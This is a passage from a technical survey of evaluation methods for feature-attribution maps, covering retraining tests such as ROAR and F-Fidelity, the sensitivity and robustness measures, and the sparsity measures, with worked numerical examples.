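ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains a network on masked images so that they are not unfamiliar to it when it is tested. ROAR computes maps for the whole training set, replaces the highest-scored pixels in every image, and trains a new network with the same architecture on the results. If the maps found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than the original. ROAR can only score a method as a whole, not a single map, and needs a new network for every method and every share of pixels removed.

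Retraining also lets information leak through the shape of the masks. If a method removes every cat, the retrained network can learn to recognise cat-shaped holes. Accuracy then stays high, so the method scores badly even though it outlined the cats well. This may be why ROAR ranked the noisy Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100 in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reduces the leakage with *noisy linear imputation*, which estimates the missing pixels from their surroundings and adds noise. A network trained to distinguish original from replaced pixels did much worse with this method than with a fixed colour. Results with and without retraining also agreed closely enough that the paper's proposed test, ROAD, omits retraining. The objection to generators applies here too, though less strongly, because a value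 estimated from the surroundings retains some of the evidence.

A more basic objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau et al., 2022) leaves ROAR out of its benchmark because a retrained network can use parts of the image that the original ignored. Suppose the original network recognises cats only by their faces. A correct map highlights the faces, but once they are removed, the retrained network learns to use the tails and remains accurate. ROAR would then penalise the map, even though the original network never used the tails.

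*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al.) describes another problem, which it calls the sign issue. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with strongly negative scores remain longest, and these are often informative. A feature can raise the correct class's logit and still lower its probability, if it raises another class's logit more. With two classes at equal logits, a feature that adds 1 to the correct class's logit and 3 to the other's reduces the correct class's probability from 0.50 to 0.12. A retrained network can use such features to predict the correct class.

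In experiments by Cai and colleagues on three small datasets, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all scored worse than random on ROAR when 90% of the features were removed. They therefore reverse the test by keeping the highest-scored features and removing the rest. Their fastest version fine-tunes only the final layer of the original network on the masked images. This takes about a hundredth of the computation of full retraining and keeps the tested network closer to the model being explained.

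With this approach, Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets, as Cai and colleagues had expected from theory. This result supports the theory less than it seems to, because the test removes features by setting them to the baseline that Integrated Gradients also uses. The test doesn't always favour Integrated Gradients, though. They measured the gap in accuracy between removing irrelevant features first and removing relevant features first, summed over removal levels. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients led SmoothGrad 21.50 to 9.58 for ResNet50, but trailed it 3.31 to 14.43 for SwinT, a transformer.

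### F-Fidelity

Zheng and colleagues fine-tune the model once, using masks that have nothing to do with any attribution. Their test works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random features missing, up to a share $\beta$ of the input.
2. Take the $s$ highest-scored features of the map under test.
3. Remove a random selection of these, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of them and at most a share $\beta$ of the whole input.
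4. Record the loss of accuracy, averaged over many inputs.
5. Do the same with the features outside the top $s$, where a good map should cause little loss.

For an input with $d$ features, step 3 removes about $\min(\alpha s,\ \beta d)$ of them. For an image with 1,024 pixels, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the test removes 50 pixels if $s=100$, but only 102 instead of 250 if $s=500$. The copy has therefore been fine-tuned on inputs with a similar number of features removed. Because the fine-tuning masks are random, they can't leak the class, and the same copy can be used for every attribution method.

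Zheng and colleagues tested fidelity measures on maps whose correct order they knew. They took maps from an established method and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each map with noise. A trustworthy measure should rank the six versions from least to most noise. The table gives the rank correlation with the correct order when the test removes important features first, with $s$ ranging from 5% to 95% of the input. A perfect result is −1, and +1 means the order is fully reversed. R-Fidelity is an earlier measure that uses random removal but no fine-tuning. SmoothGrad-squared is a variant of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them.

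| Original maps and dataset | Ordinary removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad-squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | +0.81 | +0.99 | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-squared, Tiny-ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny-ImageNet | −0.97 | +0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity is best or joint best in all four rows. R-Fidelity does equally well in three of them, so random removal alone seems to account for most of the improvement. Fine-tuning helps in the hardest case, though F-Fidelity still gets part of the order wrong there.

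All four measures ordered the image maps perfectly when they removed unimportant features first. This suggests that ordinary deletion is the less reliable direction for images, even though more of insertion's inputs are off-distribution. The pattern was reversed for a dataset of boiler sensor readings. Ordinary removal scored −0.98 with important features first, but only 0.22 with unimportant features first, where +1 is perfect. F-Fidelity scored 0.86 in the second case. So it isn't safe to assume that one direction is always more trustworthy.

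There are two main objections to F-Fidelity. First, the fine-tuned copy isn't the model that the map explains, and its robustness to missing pixels may come partly from using different features. F-Fidelity changes the copy less than ROAR does, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Second, the degraded-map test shows that a measure can detect noise in one method's maps, but not that it can correctly choose between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, whose maps differ in kind.

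### Settings that reorder the methods

Rankings of attribution methods depend on the baseline, even for a single image. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, compared one RISE map and one Grad-CAM map of a flamingo, and switching from a constant baseline to a blurred one reversed their ranking. Tomsett and colleagues found that the gradient multiplied by the input did best on deletion with the mean colour as the baseline, but SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did best with random colours. *A matter of attitude* (2023) also reports different results for white and black baselines, because white can raise the predicted class's score where black lowers it.

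The high correlations that Gevaert and colleagues found between baselines don't necessarily contradict this. On ImageNet, deletion scores with constant, blurred and random baselines had correlations of 0.75 to 0.87, and they consider these versions largely redundant. For insertion, the constant and blurred versions correlated at 0.89, but the constant and random versions at only 0.54. They calculated each method's correlation across images, then averaged over methods. The figures therefore show that, for a given method, images that score well under one baseline tend to score well under another. But if changing the baseline improved every Grad-CAM score by the same amount, Grad-CAM's correlation would be 1 even if it overtook other methods, so high correlations are compatible with a complete change in the ranking. Gevaert and colleagues also stopped deletion after 15% of the pixels, which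 limits the damage to the image.

The number of features removed per step can also change which map scores better. Suppose that deleting four features one at a time produces the outputs 1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0 with map P and 1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0 with map Q. The deletion scores are 0.450 for P and 0.425 for Q, so Q is better. If the test removes two features per step, it records only 1, 0.2, 0 for P and 1, 0.4, 0 for Q. The scores become 0.35 and 0.45, so P is better. The coarser test misses that removing P's top feature alone lowered the output by only 0.1. The effect should be small on large images with hundreds of steps, but it matters for tabular data and for tests that remove a few large patches.

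### What reliability studies found

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their approach from psychological testing, where a good test gives similar results whoever administers it. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the attribution methods, and measured the agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha_K=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means random ones. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues scored four attribution methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs. The highest alpha for any measure was 0.48. This alpha fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which deletion consistently ranked low, and to 0.13 with random colours instead of the mean colour.

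When alpha is low, a method's average rank is a poor guide to which map to trust for the next image. The measure isn't necessarily faulty, since the best method may really differ from image to image. The averages were precise because there were so many images, so a table of means can look convincing even when individual scores vary widely.

The measures also disagreed with one another. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the least important pixels first, the ranking of the methods was the reverse of the deletion ranking, and the edge detector, which ignores the model, was among the best. Edge maps give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these areas with the mean colour removes little that identifies the object. Maps with negative scores did worse in this test because their most negative pixels were removed first. Faithfulness correlation, which they calculated with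 single pixels, agreed poorly with deletion (rank correlations of 0.00 to 0.34).

All of these results came from one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues presented them as showing that unreliable results can occur. Gevaert and colleagues extended the work to 14 methods, 8 datasets and many more measures. Agreement between images was again low for most measures, though better on simple pictures such as handwritten digits, and no measure was the most consistent everywhere. Results also did not carry over between datasets. DeepSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values that takes much more computation than DeepLIFT, beat DeepLIFT on roughly 60–80% of ImageNet images by most measures, but lost on most of the handwritten digits.

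Since then, researchers have learned more about what causes unreliability than about how to eliminate it. Work on leakage, negative scores and off-distribution inputs explains several of the reversals, and the degraded maps of Zheng and colleagues allow a partial test of validity, whereas Tomsett and colleagues could test only consistency. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reuses two of the reliability tests, noting that a measure can't be valid without being reliable. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes Meta-Rank, which combines the rankings from many models, datasets and test protocols. This makes it harder for a method to rank highly through a lucky choice of settings, but it also averages away differences between settings that a user with one model and one dataset may need to know.

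### When models differ in confidence

Insertion and deletion scores depend on how confident the model is in the intact image. Brunke and colleagues point out that the probability can fall much less if it starts at 0.4 than if it starts at 0.9. This doesn't affect which of two maps scores better on the same image and model. But images the model is confident about count for more in an average, and comparisons between models are even more misleading.

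In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, for example, Zhang (2026) tested whether pruning, which sets most of a network's weights to zero, makes a vision transformer easier to interpret. As a control, Zhang also fine-tuned the original model without pruning it. All the maps came from the same attribution method, and the insertion and deletion tests both used zeros as the baseline. The scores are averages over 2,000 images.

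| Model | Confidence | Insertion | Insertion divided by confidence | Deletion | Deletion in random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.775 | 0.599 | 0.770 | 0.216 | 0.394 |
| Fine-tuned, not pruned | 0.889 | 0.708 | 0.790 | 0.210 | 0.385 |
| 90% pruned, then fine-tuned | 0.591 | 0.354 | 0.577 | 0.084 | 0.093 |

Fine-tuning alone raised the insertion score by 18%, from 0.599 to 0.708, but this overstates the improvement in the maps because the model also became more confident. Dividing each image's score by the model's confidence in the intact image reduces the increase to less than 3%, from 0.770 to 0.790.

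A deletion score can still be misleading after dividing by confidence. The heavily pruned model has by far the best deletion score, 0.084, and still looks best after division, at 0.131 compared with 0.265 for the original. But removing pixels in random order gives 0.093 (last column), almost as low as the 0.084 from following the map. The map's advantage over a random order is only 0.01, down from 0.18 in the original model. Zhang concludes that the pruned model is fragile rather than better explained.

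The two corrections can disagree. For insertion, the map's advantage over a random order grew from 0.20 to 0.32 with fine-tuning, which suggests a real improvement, while division shows hardly any. With pixels inserted at random, the original model reaches on average about 51% of its full confidence and the fine-tuned one about 43%, so the fine-tuned model's map is compared with a lower baseline. Neither figure alone is enough to tell whether the maps improved, so a comparison between models should include both.

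Other normalised scores rescale the whole curve. Cai and colleagues mention a 2025 method of their own that normalises the area over the deletion curve to make it less sensitive to the initial confidence. A simple way to do this for recorded outputs $h_0,\dots,h_n$ is

$$\tilde h_i=\frac{h_i-h_n}{h_0-h_n}$$

so that every deletion curve runs from 1 to 0 and every image has equal weight. The formula becomes unstable when the two ends are close together. For cases like the earlier loan applicant, whose output is higher at the baseline than at the real input, it also reverses which score is better. Like division by confidence, it can't distinguish a good map from a fragile model.

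### Checks to run first

A map's fidelity score should be reported with its difference from a **random-order control**, which is the score of random pixel orders on the same images, with the same baseline and step size. Tomsett and colleagues averaged 100 random orders per image. Since random pixels are scattered, a compact map also needs a control made of randomly placed patches of similar size. An edge detector is a useful extra control because it doesn't use the model, so if it ranks highly, the test is measuring something other than how well a map reflects the model.

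One check is to compute the score with two baselines that fail in different ways, such as a constant colour, which creates sharp edges, and a strong blur, which leaves some information behind. Two shades of grey would reveal little because they fail in similar ways. If the order of the methods changes between baselines, the ranking depends on the baseline and there is no overall winner.

One check is to mix 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% noise into one of the maps and score each version. The scores should get steadily worse as the noise increases. If they don't, the measure can't rank maps of this kind on this model, even if it can rank maps from other methods. For a compact map, the check is worth repeating with whole patches shuffled instead, so that the degraded versions differ from the original in accuracy but not in texture.

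Comparing methods image by image and reporting how often each one wins can reveal differences that the mean hides. Suppose method A has deletion scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.13 and 0.60 on five images, and method B has 0.15, 0.16, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.20. Lower is better, so B has the better mean, 0.168 against 0.212, but A wins on four of the five images. Gevaert and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works on paired differences and doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed. Methods that use random sampling also need several runs per image. When Brunke and colleagues ran RISE three times with 32,768 masks each, the maps met the study's similarity threshold on only 389 of 1,000 images.

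## Measuring sensitivity to small input changes

Sensitivity tests make small changes to the input, recompute the attribution map after each change, and measure how much the new map differs from the original. Running them therefore requires the attribution method, not just one finished map. Fidelity tests instead make large changes to the input and record how the model's output changes.

### Three formulas

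Let $\phi(x)$ be the map for input $x$. Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, is the largest change in the map when the input moves by at most a radius $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x,r)=\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|$$

Average sensitivity takes the mean over the same neighbourhood instead of the maximum:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{avg}}(x,r)=\mathbb{E}_{\|y-x\|\le r}\,\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|$$

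Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, also divide by how far the input moved. The result is the local Lipschitz ratio:

$$L(x,r)=\max_{0<\|y-x\|\le r}\frac{\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|}{\|y-x\|}$$

No neighbour is further away than $r$, so max-sensitivity is at most $r$ times the Lipschitz ratio. But a bound on max-sensitivity doesn't bound the ratio, as an example from Yeh and colleagues shows. Their continuous function of two features has a gradient that switches between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. At the input $(20,\,11.9)$ the output is 16 and the gradient is $(1,0)$, while at $(20,\,12.1)$ the output is 16.1 and the gradient is $(0,1)$. The gradient map changes by a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt2\approx1.414$ and the inputs are 0.2 apart, so the ratio is about 7. If the inputs are 0.02 apart, on either side of the switch, the map still changes by 1.414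 but the ratio is about 71, and it grows without limit as the inputs get closer.

Many neural networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, so their gradients can jump when a small input change switches a unit on or off. The Lipschitz ratio of a gradient map can therefore be infinite, while max-sensitivity is finite as long as the scores are bounded. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity for this reason.

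### Estimating a maximum from samples

Checking every nearby input is impossible, so evaluators usually add random noise of at most $r$ to each feature, recompute the map, and repeat. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, calculates both sensitivity measures from the same noisy copies, using the largest change for one measure and the mean change for the other. With 50 copies, each input needs 51 maps, including the map of the original. If each map comes from SmoothGrad with 200 noisy gradients, as in the experiments of Yeh and colleagues, one image requires 10,200 gradient computations.

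The largest change among 50 samples can't exceed the true maximum and is usually lower. If 1% of the neighbourhood produces a drastically different map, the chance that at least one of $n$ samples lands there is $1-0.99^n$, which is 39% for 50 samples and 10% for 10. Estimates of max-sensitivity tend to rise with the number of samples, so it isn't fair to compare a method tested with 10 samples to one tested with 50. The sample mean doesn't have this bias.

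A directed search finds larger changes for the same effort. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose each new point. They allowed 200 evaluations per input for most methods but only 40 for SHAP and LIME, because these are slow. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly altered copies of the input. They concluded that methods like SHAP and LIME are less stable than gradient-based ones, even though the shorter search should have made them look more stable.

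*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm that selects the noisy copies that changed the map most, mixes their pixels, alters some at random and repeats the process. Copies that the model puts in a different class get a negative score to steer the search away from them. *SAFARI* also estimates how common large changes are, which the maximum change can't show. It splits this rare event into a sequence of more likely ones. If each of five successive thresholds has a conditional probability of 0.1, the final event has a probability of $10^{-5}$, and simple sampling would need about 100,000 maps to find one example.

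Sampling and searching both give lower bounds on the maximum change in attribution. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) gives upper bounds, using the derivative of the attribution with respect to the input. These bounds held for all 10 million attacked samples in its experiments. The Euclidean version relies on a first-order approximation, so it should be most reliable for small radii.

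### Settings that change the result

Papers use the name max-sensitivity for different calculations. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, divides the change in the attribution map by the change in the input, so its max-sensitivity is a sampled Lipschitz ratio.

| Source | Neighbours | Reported value, after rescaling the maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yeh and colleagues | 50 random points, each feature moved by up to 0.1 | largest Euclidean change |
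| Gevaert and colleagues | 50 random points, radius 0.1 | largest change in any single score |
| *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* | 50 random directions, Euclidean distance 0.1 | largest Euclidean change |
| *FRInGe* | 10 random points, each feature moved by up to 0.02 | largest Euclidean change divided by the distance moved |

**Radius and norm.** A larger radius includes all the neighbours of a smaller one, so the true maximum cannot fall as the radius grows. How far the input can move at a given radius depends on the norm. If each of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit can change by up to 0.1, the image can move by a Euclidean distance of up to $0.1\sqrt{784}=2.8$, which is 28 times as far as a Euclidean radius of 0.1 allows.

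Measured sensitivity also depends on the norm used to compare the maps. Suppose a map spreads its scores evenly over 10,000 pixels and has a Euclidean norm of 1, so each score is 0.01. If every score changes sign, the Euclidean change is 2, the largest possible. But no single score changes by more than 0.02, so the map would count as very stable under the version used by Gevaert and colleagues.

Halving every score in a map halves all three measures, although the map still highlights the same features in the same proportions. A method can therefore look stable simply because its scores are small. Dividing each map by its norm removes this advantage, but it also hides any change that doubles every score, and it magnifies trivial differences when all the scores are close to zero. For example, a change from $(0.001,0)$ to $(0,0.001)$ measures 0.0014 before rescaling and 1.414 after it.

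Max-sensitivity values may not be comparable even within the same paper. For gradient maps of handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues report 0.56 in one table and 2.32 in another. The Euclidean distance between two maps with a norm of 1 can't exceed 2, so the 2.32 must come from a different scaling.

Yeh and colleagues include every neighbour within the radius, even if the model's prediction changes. Bhatt and colleagues include only real data points that receive the same prediction as the original input. This condition matters a great deal when noise often changes the prediction. For an example image in *Rethinking Robustness*, the model misclassified about half of the noisy copies when the noise was up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% when it was up to 0.06. If each map explains the class predicted for its own copy, many of these maps explain a different class from the original map and should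 differ from it.

Using real data points also avoids unnatural inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do this for records of criminal defendants, which have categorical features, because adding 0.1 to a category is not very meaningful. But an input may have few or no real neighbours within a small radius, especially if it is an image.

### A constant map gets a perfect score

A method that returns the same map for every input is useless, but it scores zero on all three measures. Yeh and colleagues point out that such a method is therefore optimal for max-sensitivity. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) makes the same point about explanations that just list the relevant features.

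A method doesn't have to be constant to lower its sensitivity this way. Replacing $\phi(x)$ with $(1-\lambda)\phi(x)+\lambda c$, where $c$ is any fixed map, multiplies the unscaled sensitivity by $1-\lambda$. Adding a constant can lower the sensitivity even when the maps are rescaled to unit norm. For example, the change from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ measures 1.414. Adding 1 to every score gives $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, and after division by their norm of $\sqrt5$ the change is only 0.632. The ranking of the features doesn't change, so the insertion and deletion scores would stay the same.

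### Why sparse maps can look more sensitive

An attribution map with a Euclidean norm of 1 can change the most when all its weight is on one feature. If that weight moves to another feature, the map changes by 1.414. If a map with the same norm spreads its weight evenly over 90 of an input's 100 features, any other map of this kind must share at least 80 of those features, so the two can differ by at most $\sqrt{20/90}=0.471$. Even at this maximum, the denser map gets a better sensitivity score than the one-feature map whose weight moved.

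Scaling the maps so that the scores add up to 1 favours dense maps even more. If ten features with a score of 0.1 each lose all their weight to ten other features, the Euclidean distance between the two maps is only 0.447, compared with 1.414 when a single feature with a score of 1 loses all its weight to another. In both cases, none of the features in the original explanation remain.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that small changes to images of digits affected LIME more than the other methods they tested. They attributed this to LIME's sparse maps, which score whole patches of the image. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because LIME also relies on random sampling. Still, comparing a sparse method with a dense one on max-sensitivity alone is risky. It would be fairer to compare each result with the largest change possible for a map of the same sparsity.

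The geometry doesn't make the instability of sparse maps unreal, since two nearly identical loan applicants could still get entirely different reasons.

### Overlap of the top features

Many users look only at the highest-scored features, so some studies measure how many of these stay the same. If $S$ and $T$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-scored features before and after the change, the top-k overlap is

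$$\frac{|S\cap T|}{k}$$

Overlap ignores the size of the scores and can disagree with the measures above. Suppose the original scores are $(0.40,\,0.31,\,0.29)$ and $k=2$. Changing them to $(0.40,\,0.29,\,0.31)$ moves them a Euclidean distance of only 0.03 but reduces the overlap to 50%. Changing them to $(0.70,\,0.20,\,0.10)$ moves them 13 times as far but leaves the overlap at 100%. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with an image, where the altered map closer to the original kept 36% of the top 50 pixels and the more distant one kept 92%.

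Very sparse maps can get misleadingly high overlaps. If only 200 pixels have non-zero scores and $k=1{,}000$, the sorting routine fills the other 800 places with zero-score pixels. It may choose nearly the same 800 both times, so the overlap can be about 80% even if all 200 pixels with non-zero scores have changed.

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, object that top-k overlap penalises a map for moving by a pixel or two, which a person would hardly notice. Their alternative, LENS, counts a top pixel as preserved if it lies within $w$ pixels of a top pixel in the other map. They tested it on two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, by altering the images to displace the top pixels in their Integrated Gradients maps. The top-k overlap fell to around 40%, but the LENS score with $w=1$ was above 90%, so most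 of the top pixels had moved only slightly.

LENS can also give unrelated maps high scores. Kamath and colleagues prove that widening the window can only raise the score. On a 28 × 28 image with $k=100$, two maps with randomly scattered top pixels would have an overlap of about 13% and a LENS score of about 69% for $w=1$. On a 224 × 224 image with $k=1{,}000$ and $w=3$, the figures would be 2% and 62%. Real maps are more clustered, so their chance level will differ, but it needs to be reported. Under random noise on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients had an overlap of 26% and a LENS score of 71% for $w=3$. The LENS score is much higher, but it may exceed its chance level by less than the overlap does.

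Kamath and colleagues also showed people pairs of maps, one for the original image and one for an altered copy, and reported that 70.37% of responses agreed with LENS and 29.63% with top-k overlap. This is weak support for LENS because they counted a response as agreeing with overlap only if the person preferred the original map, and counted every other answer in favour of LENS, including a preference for the altered map.

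**Ranking thickness.** Overlap doesn't show how close the top features came to losing their places. An earlier version of the work by Chen and colleagues, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), first defines thickness as the probability that two features keep their order as the input moves towards a random neighbour. It then replaces the probability with the average gap between their scores, which is easier to optimise. If $x_t$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way from $x$ to the neighbour $x'$, and the $n$ features are numbered from highest to lowest score at $x$, the top-k thickness is

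$$\Theta_k(x)=\frac{1}{k(n-k)}\sum_{i\le k}\sum_{j>k}\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\int_0^1\big(\phi_i(x_t)-\phi_j(x_t)\big)\,dt\right]$$

A large value means that the top features' scores stay well above the others. Unlike the probability, the average gap halves when all the scores halve, so thickness has the same scaling problem as max-sensitivity.

The 2024 paper uses this measure in a training method called R2ET, which widens the gaps between top and other features and penalises sharp curvature in the model's output. Chen and colleagues then attacked the gradient maps while keeping the prediction the same. One attack maximised the Euclidean change, and the other tried to swap the ranking of features. On a dataset of brain networks, a normally trained model kept 81.1% of its top 50 features under the Euclidean attack but only 45.5% under the ranking attack, so testing only the Euclidean attack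 would have overstated the model's robustness. R2ET raised the figure for the ranking attack to 71.6%, and on handwritten digits it raised the equivalent figure from 59.0% to 85.7%.

R2ET didn't help on every dataset. On bank data with 18 features, the full method lowered the share of top features kept from 83.0% to 80.4%, although a version without the curvature penalty kept all of them. Thickness predicted how hard an explanation was to attack. In one R2ET model, thickness had a correlation of 0.89 with the number of attack steps before the first swap, compared with 0.06 for the curvature measure that earlier defences minimise, but this was on a single dataset and the model had been trained to increase thickness. R2ET also changes the model, so its gains don't show that the gradient has become a better explanation method.

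### Unstable explainers and unstable models

High sensitivity can come from the attribution method or from the model. Running the method twice on the same input helps to separate the two. If the maps differ, as they can for LIME and RISE because of random sampling, the model can't be the cause of the difference. Sensitivity measured for such a method includes this variation unless the random draws are fixed.

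Gradients are at the other extreme because they are exact derivatives, so if a gradient map jumps, the model's local behaviour has jumped too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found two almost indistinguishable photographs of a bull mastiff whose gradient maps were remarkably different, even though the network gave them probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307.

For other methods, sensitivity depends on both the model and the method. In another of their examples, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear model, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) shows theoretically that explanations tend to be more stable when the model's output is locally smooth. When Yeh and colleagues switched to a digit classifier trained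 on adversarial examples, the max-sensitivity of SHAP fell from 0.35 to 0.23, although SHAP itself was unchanged. *EvalAttAI* (2023) also notes that robust models tend to do better on sensitivity, but that a better sensitivity score doesn't show how much the highlighted pixels matter to the model.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the purpose of an explanation determines whether it should be stable when the model isn't. Someone debugging a model needs to see its unstable reactions to background noise. But someone using the model to learn about the world wants to know which features it relies on consistently, and may need an explanation that is more stable than the model.

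Agarwal and colleagues argue that explanations should vary where the model's behaviour does, and divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model. Their relative output stability, in which higher values mean less stable, is

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|h(x)-h(x')\|,\ \epsilon\big)}$$

where $h$ gives the logits, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $x'$ ranges over neighbours with the same prediction. If the relative change in the map is 0.5, ROS is 0.25 when the logits move by 2 and 50 when they move by 0.01. A second version divides by the relative change in the network's internal representation instead. This is useful because a network can reach the same output by a different internal route, as may have happened with the bull mastiff.

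The evaluation covered seven explanation methods on three tabular datasets, with 100 inputs per dataset and 50 noisy copies of each. SmoothGrad was the most stable on average. The formula divides by each original score, which exaggerates changes in small scores. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as a 900% change, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 counts as 20%. If the original score is zero, as most scores in a sparse map may be, this fraction is undefined, and $\epsilon$ doesn't help because it protects only the measure's overall denominator. The measure therefore needs modification before it can be used to compare sparse and dense maps.

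### Comparing only inputs that the model treats alike

*Rethinking Robustness* takes a different approach and restricts the neighbours. Its measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), accepts a neighbour $\tilde x$ only if it is close to $x$ and the logit of the predicted class, $F_y$, differs by at most $\delta$. OSR is the average Euclidean change in the map over these neighbours, so lower is better:

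$$\mathrm{OSR}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|_2,\qquad |F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta,\quad \|\tilde x-x\|_2\le\rho$$

Kiourti and colleagues, who developed OSR, train a generative adversarial network to produce suitable neighbours. One part of the network generates images, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones, which here are about 1,500 copies of the input. Additional training terms control the logit and encourage the same predicted class. Each input needs its own generator, which takes about 46 seconds to train for a small photograph and 3 minutes for a chest X-ray.

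Kiourti and colleagues compared well-trained and badly trained models on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. The badly trained models were trained for only one or two passes over the data. On the X-rays, the badly trained model was 76.5% accurate, compared with 94.5% for the well-trained one. Ordinary sensitivity ranked the attribution methods differently for the two kinds of model. On the photographs, Integrated Gradients was the least stable method for the well-trained model but the fourth most stable for the badly trained one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both models on every dataset, which they take as evidence that it measures the attribution method and not the model.

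That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. OSR doesn't rescale the maps, so a method with small scores could rank as stable for every model. A constant map would also have a perfect OSR and rank first regardless of training. The experiment would be more convincing if the ranking stayed the same after rescaling and if a method known to be unstable ranked as unstable.

The restriction on neighbours is also looser than it sounds. The experiments use a large $\delta$, such as 5. If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 5 in the predicted class's logit divides that class's odds by about 148. As printed, the training term for the logit pushes it down until it has fallen by $\delta$ and doesn't penalize further falls, so the term doesn't enforce the limit by itself. Even an exact match in outputs wouldn't guarantee that the model treats two inputs alike, because inputs with equal outputs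 can have different gradients.

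## Measuring sparsity and what changing it does to the other scores

Sparsity takes less computation to measure than the other two qualities, because it depends only on the scores in the map. It is also easy to change after the map has been computed, without learning anything more about the model, so what a reported trade-off means depends on how the sparse maps were produced.

### Three measures on one small map

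Bhatt and colleagues turn each score into its share of the map's total magnitude and take the entropy of the shares:

$$p_i=\frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j|\phi_j|},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one feature has all the magnitude and $\ln d$ when all $d$ features have equal shares, so a lower value means a sparser map. The map $(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)$ has an entropy of 0.898, and the maximum for three features is $\ln 3=1.099$.

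The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Let $c_{(1)}\le\dots\le c_{(N)}$ be the absolute scores in ascending order. In the form used in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), the index is

$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_j c_{(j)}}\cdot\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N}$$

The Gini index is 0 when all the scores are equal and $1-1/N$ when only one feature has a nonzero score, so a higher value means a sparser map. In the example, it is $1-2\,(0.1\cdot\tfrac56+0.3\cdot\tfrac36+0.6\cdot\tfrac16)=0.333$. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, checked common measures against six properties that a sparsity measure should have, and only the Gini index had all six. The Hoyer measure, which compares the sum of the scores with their Euclidean norm, also has all six if the number of features is fixed.

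In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) count the features that score above a threshold of 0.01. All three features in the example pass. The count is easy to explain to a user, but it depends on the scale of the map. Dividing every score by 100 lowers the count from 3 to 0 and leaves the entropy and the Gini index unchanged. Their formula also leaves out negative scores. The earlier loan applicant, with −0.20 for debt, −0.10 for credit history and +0.05 for income, would have a count of 1, for income, the least important feature. Using shares of the total magnitude instead of raw scores fixes both problems.

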